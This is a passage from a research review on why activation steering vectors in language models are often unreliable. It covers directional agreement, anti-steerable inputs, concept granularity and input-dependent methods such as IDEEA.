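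Torop and colleagues found these vectors in the outputs of attention heads, the components within a layer that move information between tokens. They did not look for them in the residual stream, where CAA adds its vector. For each of the 15 combinations of three models and five concepts, they selected the three inverted vectors with the strongest effects. The resulting 45 vectors show that inversion occurs in every combination tested, but not how often. Complete inversion may be less common in the residual stream, since even Braun and colleagues' least steerable group of datasets had a positive mean effect.

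The cause of the inversion is also unknown. When Torop and colleagues added an inverted vector at one head, later heads that also detect the concept tended to shift as if the concept were absent, whereas with ordinary vectors they shifted as if it were present. The sign of this shift correctly classified 81 per cent of 90 vectors, half of them inverted. Torop and colleagues describe the shift as a correlate of the inversion, not an explanation.

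The shift is useful because measuring it doesn't require generating text. Torop and colleagues used it to decide which vectors to reverse in an established method that steers many heads at once, and this improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments. The improvement suggests that inverted vectors are common enough among well-separated heads to interfere with steering.

### What the measures can predict

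The evidence supports using directional agreement and the separation measures to predict which datasets will produce effective steering vectors, at least for multiple-choice questions. d′ can narrow down which layers to try, but researchers still have to steer at each of those layers and check the results, including whether the behaviour moves in the intended direction. These studies provide no way to predict whether steering will help or have the opposite effect on an individual input.

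## Why do the directions disagree, and can it be repaired?

Braun argues that steering is unreliable when the model does not represent the behaviour as a single direction. CAA shifts every activation by the same vector, λs. If making an answer more patient requires a different change on each question, no constant vector can make all of those changes, however accurately researchers estimate it. The remedy would be a more flexible intervention, for instance one that multiplies the activation by a matrix before adding a constant:

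a → Ma + b

The shift is then (M − I)a + b, where I is the identity matrix, so it depends on the activation a. Such methods already exist, but Braun and colleagues are unsure whether their findings about agreement apply to these methods. If Braun is right, no single direction would show whether the behaviour is present, so reading a model's internal state would have the same limit as steering it.

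### Seven kinds of training prompt

Braun's main evidence is a comparison of seven ways to write the training prompts. Each uses at least one of an attached answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Braun left out the version with none of these because the two prompts in a pair would be identical. When a prompt had no attached answer, Braun recorded the activation at its last token.

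The resulting vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but they performed about equally well on average. Depending on the prompt type, 29 to 43 per cent of test questions were anti-steerable. Datasets that responded well to one type of vector usually responded well to the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types.

Braun and colleagues conclude that unreliability is mainly a property of the model's representation, which better training data can't fix. But all seven prompt types use the same questions, and if a dataset's questions test several different things, adding an instruction won't change that. So the training data may lack a consistent direction even if the model has one. The prompt type also made some difference on the six most steerable datasets, where the share of anti-steerable questions ranged from 9.5 to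 22.5 per cent.

Correlations between prompt types were much weaker for individual questions than for whole datasets, and the vectors built from worked examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others. So different vectors often fail on different questions. This fits the idea that different questions need different directions, but it also suggests that many of the failures depend on the vector and are not fixed features of the question.

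### Higher agreement without better steering

Adding instructions or worked examples made the activation differences agree more, but it did not make steering more reliable. With an instruction and no attached answer, vectors built from only 10 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full vector on most datasets. By the convergence formula given earlier, this corresponds to a directional agreement of about 0.7 or more, compared with 0.48 for the most steerable datasets under the standard prompt.

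As with the prompt-based vectors in the previous section, the likely reason is that the two instructions differ in the same way in every pair. This raises agreement even if the model's response to the questions varies as much as before. Researchers should therefore compare agreement only between datasets that use the same prompt format.

If agreement itself made steering reliable, raising it should have made steering more reliable. The result fits better with Braun's suggestion that agreement and reliability have a common cause in how the model represents the behaviour. However, Braun tested every vector on the standard format, which may favour vectors trained on that format.

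Vectors can also point in different directions without having different effects. To a first approximation, adding v with strength λ to an activation changes the logits by λJv, where the matrix J describes how each logit responds to small changes in the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect to this approximation. Some disagreement between activation differences could therefore be harmless because it has little effect on the logits.

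In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) tested this on five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They built one vector from the mean activation difference and another from the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the average trait scores they produced differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

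Similar scores are weak evidence that two vectors are equivalent, because two vectors with little effect would also score similarly. Venkatesh and Kurapath also added a random vector of equal length at right angles to the steering vector. This changed the logits by 54 to 105 per cent as much as steering had, even though the trait scores barely changed. The experiments support the narrower claim that similar average behaviour doesn't show that two vectors represent the same thing, or that either is the model's own direction for the trait.

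### Is a good direction just hard to find?

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single direction often exists, but finding the right layer and multiplier can take a lot of searching. Researchers who use one layer for every behaviour may conclude that no such direction exists when they have only failed to find it.

They tested 20 concepts, including sycophancy, humour and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept, they combined five pairs of contrasting instructions with 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences at every layer. A language model gave each steered answer two grades from 0 to 100, one for how strongly it showed the concept and one for coherence. The final score was the average of the two.

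Their alignment measure, 𝒜, averages the pairwise cosine described earlier over all pairs of activation differences at a layer. They computed it at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, but built the steering vectors from activations averaged over the answer.

An automated search over all layers and nine multipliers needed 13.7 trials on average to come within 5 per cent of the best score it eventually found. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment lowered this to 8.2 trials, which Robertson and colleagues report as a 39.8 per cent reduction. The best score changed by only 0.16 points on average, although it fell noticeably for 8 of the 60 combinations of concept and model. Some of the reduction in trials may come from having fewer layers to try, since the comparison was with a search over every layer.

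The best layers did vary widely, for example from 5 to 45 in Llama 3.3 70B. This variation is a good reason to distrust negative results from a single layer. It is a weaker objection to Braun's results, because Tan and colleagues had already repeated the layer search on the worst multiple-choice datasets and found that the best layer rarely changed.

The best scores in Gemma 3 27B ranged from 74 to 93, so a single vector worked fairly well for every concept. The other two models had much lower scores for some concepts. For "evil", the best score was 55 in Gemma 2 2B and 60 in Llama 3.3 70B. A perfectly coherent answer with no trace of the concept would score 50. These scores are averages over 100 questions, so a vector with a good score can still be unreliable in the way Braun describes.

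### Concept granularity

Even with a good search, some concepts remained difficult. Robertson and colleagues relate this to whether the activation differences vary with the instructions or with the question. They define concept granularity as

G = γ / 𝒜

where γ is the average cosine similarity between differences that share a question but use different instructions. For example, if γ is 0.6 and 𝒜 is 0.5, G is 1.2. A high value means that the instructions agree on a direction for each question, but that this direction changes from one question to the next. The published value for each concept is an average over layers.

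Across the 60 combinations of concept and model, granularity correlated with the number of trials needed (0.44) and with the best score found (−0.46). Each correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variance, so granularity is only a rough guide to difficulty.

G also depends on how much the directions differ between instructions. A fifth of the cross-question pairs in 𝒜 share the same instructions. If each pair of instructions gives a consistent direction but the five directions differ, the cross-question pairs that share instructions raise 𝒜 and can push G below 1. Half of the concepts in Gemma 3 27B had a G below 1, which can therefore reflect disagreement between instructions as well as stability across questions.

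Robertson and colleagues call some of the disagreement removable. If some instruction pairs point in a different direction from the rest, researchers can average only the largest group that agrees. If a few very long differences dominate the mean, researchers can first rescale every difference to length 1. Both repairs had modest effects. Grouping the instructions passed a small pilot test in 6 of the 60 combinations, with gains of at most 3.2 points. Rescaling improved 12 of the 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, by up to 6.5 points, but the measure used to predict when rescaling would help didn't work in the other two models.

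The remaining problem is that the direction rotates from question to question. Robertson and colleagues attributed 42 per cent of the variation in direction to the question, 16 per cent to the instructions and 42 per cent to the specific combination of the two. They then tried to build better vectors for eight concepts. Giving more weight to consistent instructions improved the score by 0.1 points, and dropping the least consistent pair lowered it by 0.7. They conclude that no single vector can remove the variation between questions.

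This partly supports Braun. When the direction changes with the question, a single vector has to be a compromise, and the negative correlation with the best score suggests that better searching doesn't fully make up for this. But the compromise can still work well. The concept with the highest granularity in Gemma 3 27B, a habit of citing books and news outlets, scored 87.6.

The 42 per cent may also overstate the problem. Robertson and colleagues calculated it from activations averaged over the answers, and answers about cooking and politics contain different words regardless of the concept. Some of the variation could reflect the topic and have little effect on steering. To find out how much of the variation matters, researchers would need to test whether a vector built for one type of question steers that type better than the general vector does.

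### When similar differences have opposite effects

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction but drops the one that independent concepts lie at right angles. When a model has more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same activation difference. Similarly, walking north-east can take you to the same point as walking north and then east.

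For each input, the cylinder's axis runs from the current activation to one that would express the target concept. A steering vector estimated from many examples usually points partly away from this axis. Some of its sideways components help the concept appear and others suppress it, depending on the mixture of concepts in the input. This mixture can't be identified from the activation difference, so Gao and colleagues argue that the same steering vector can have opposite effects on two inputs with the same difference.

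They tested a consequence of this using 100 concepts. If similar activation differences implied similar responses, inputs with similar differences should start to show the concept at similar multipliers. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlation was −0.034, practically zero. This fits the hypothesis, but a noisy measure of when the concept appears could also explain it. The result also doesn't show that the geometry is a cylinder.

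It is compatible with Braun's correlations, which concern whole datasets, not individual inputs. In representation engineering, inspecting activation differences therefore can't replace testing the steered model on individual inputs.

### Repairing the vector or changing it for each input

Before steering, researchers can check how closely the directions of the activation differences agree. If agreement is low, they can inspect the training pairs for questions that test different things, and regroup the pairs or remove those that conflict. They can then search over layers and multipliers. If the direction still changes with the question, the remaining option is to let the vector depend on the input.

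*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this at selected attention heads. It divides the positive and negative activations separately into two to six clusters each, then matches each negative cluster with a positive one to get a steering direction. At every step of the answer, the method picks a direction based on the current activation, so two inputs can receive different vectors for the same behaviour.

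They tested six models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by refusing to answer. The table gives average improvements over the unsteered models. The last column is calculated from the published scores and leaves out Gemma 2 2B, whose score rose from 0.28 to 0.57 with the version of IDEEA shown.

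| Method | All six models | Without Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 10.8% | 12% |
| One fixed direction per attention head | 16.2% | 6% |
| Fixed projections of the activation | 17.4% | 21% |
| IDEEA | 34.2% | 20% |

IDEEA had the best score in four of the six models. The most informative comparison is with the method that also steers attention heads but uses one fixed direction per head. IDEEA's advantage over that method holds with or without Gemma 2 2B, but its lead over fixed projections depends on that model. Fixed projections use the same matrices for every input, but the shift they produce varies with the activation, so their success also supports Braun's case for interventions more flexible than a constant vector.

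Steering still fails on many inputs. When Wang and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B to turn left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones, the better version of IDEEA succeeded on 50.6 per cent of inputs, compared with 45.6 per cent for CAA and 12 per cent without steering. The gap between IDEEA and CAA is smaller than the variation between test splits. The inputs on which IDEEA failed are not necessarily anti-steerable, because steering can shift an opinion to the right without making it right-leaning.

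Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, keep a fixed direction for each concept and adapt the multiplier to the prompt. They draw candidate multipliers from a bell-shaped distribution, which they adjust according to the cosine similarity between the steering vector and a vector for the concept in the prompt. They then compare the logit differences that the candidates produce. The method improved the logit difference on over 77 per cent of prompts. The remainder, up to 23 per cent, is smaller than the third of questions that Braun and colleagues found to be anti-steerable, but the datasets and models differ. Some of the gain also comes from trying several multipliers on the same prompt, and choosing between them by logit difference requires knowing which answer steering should favour.
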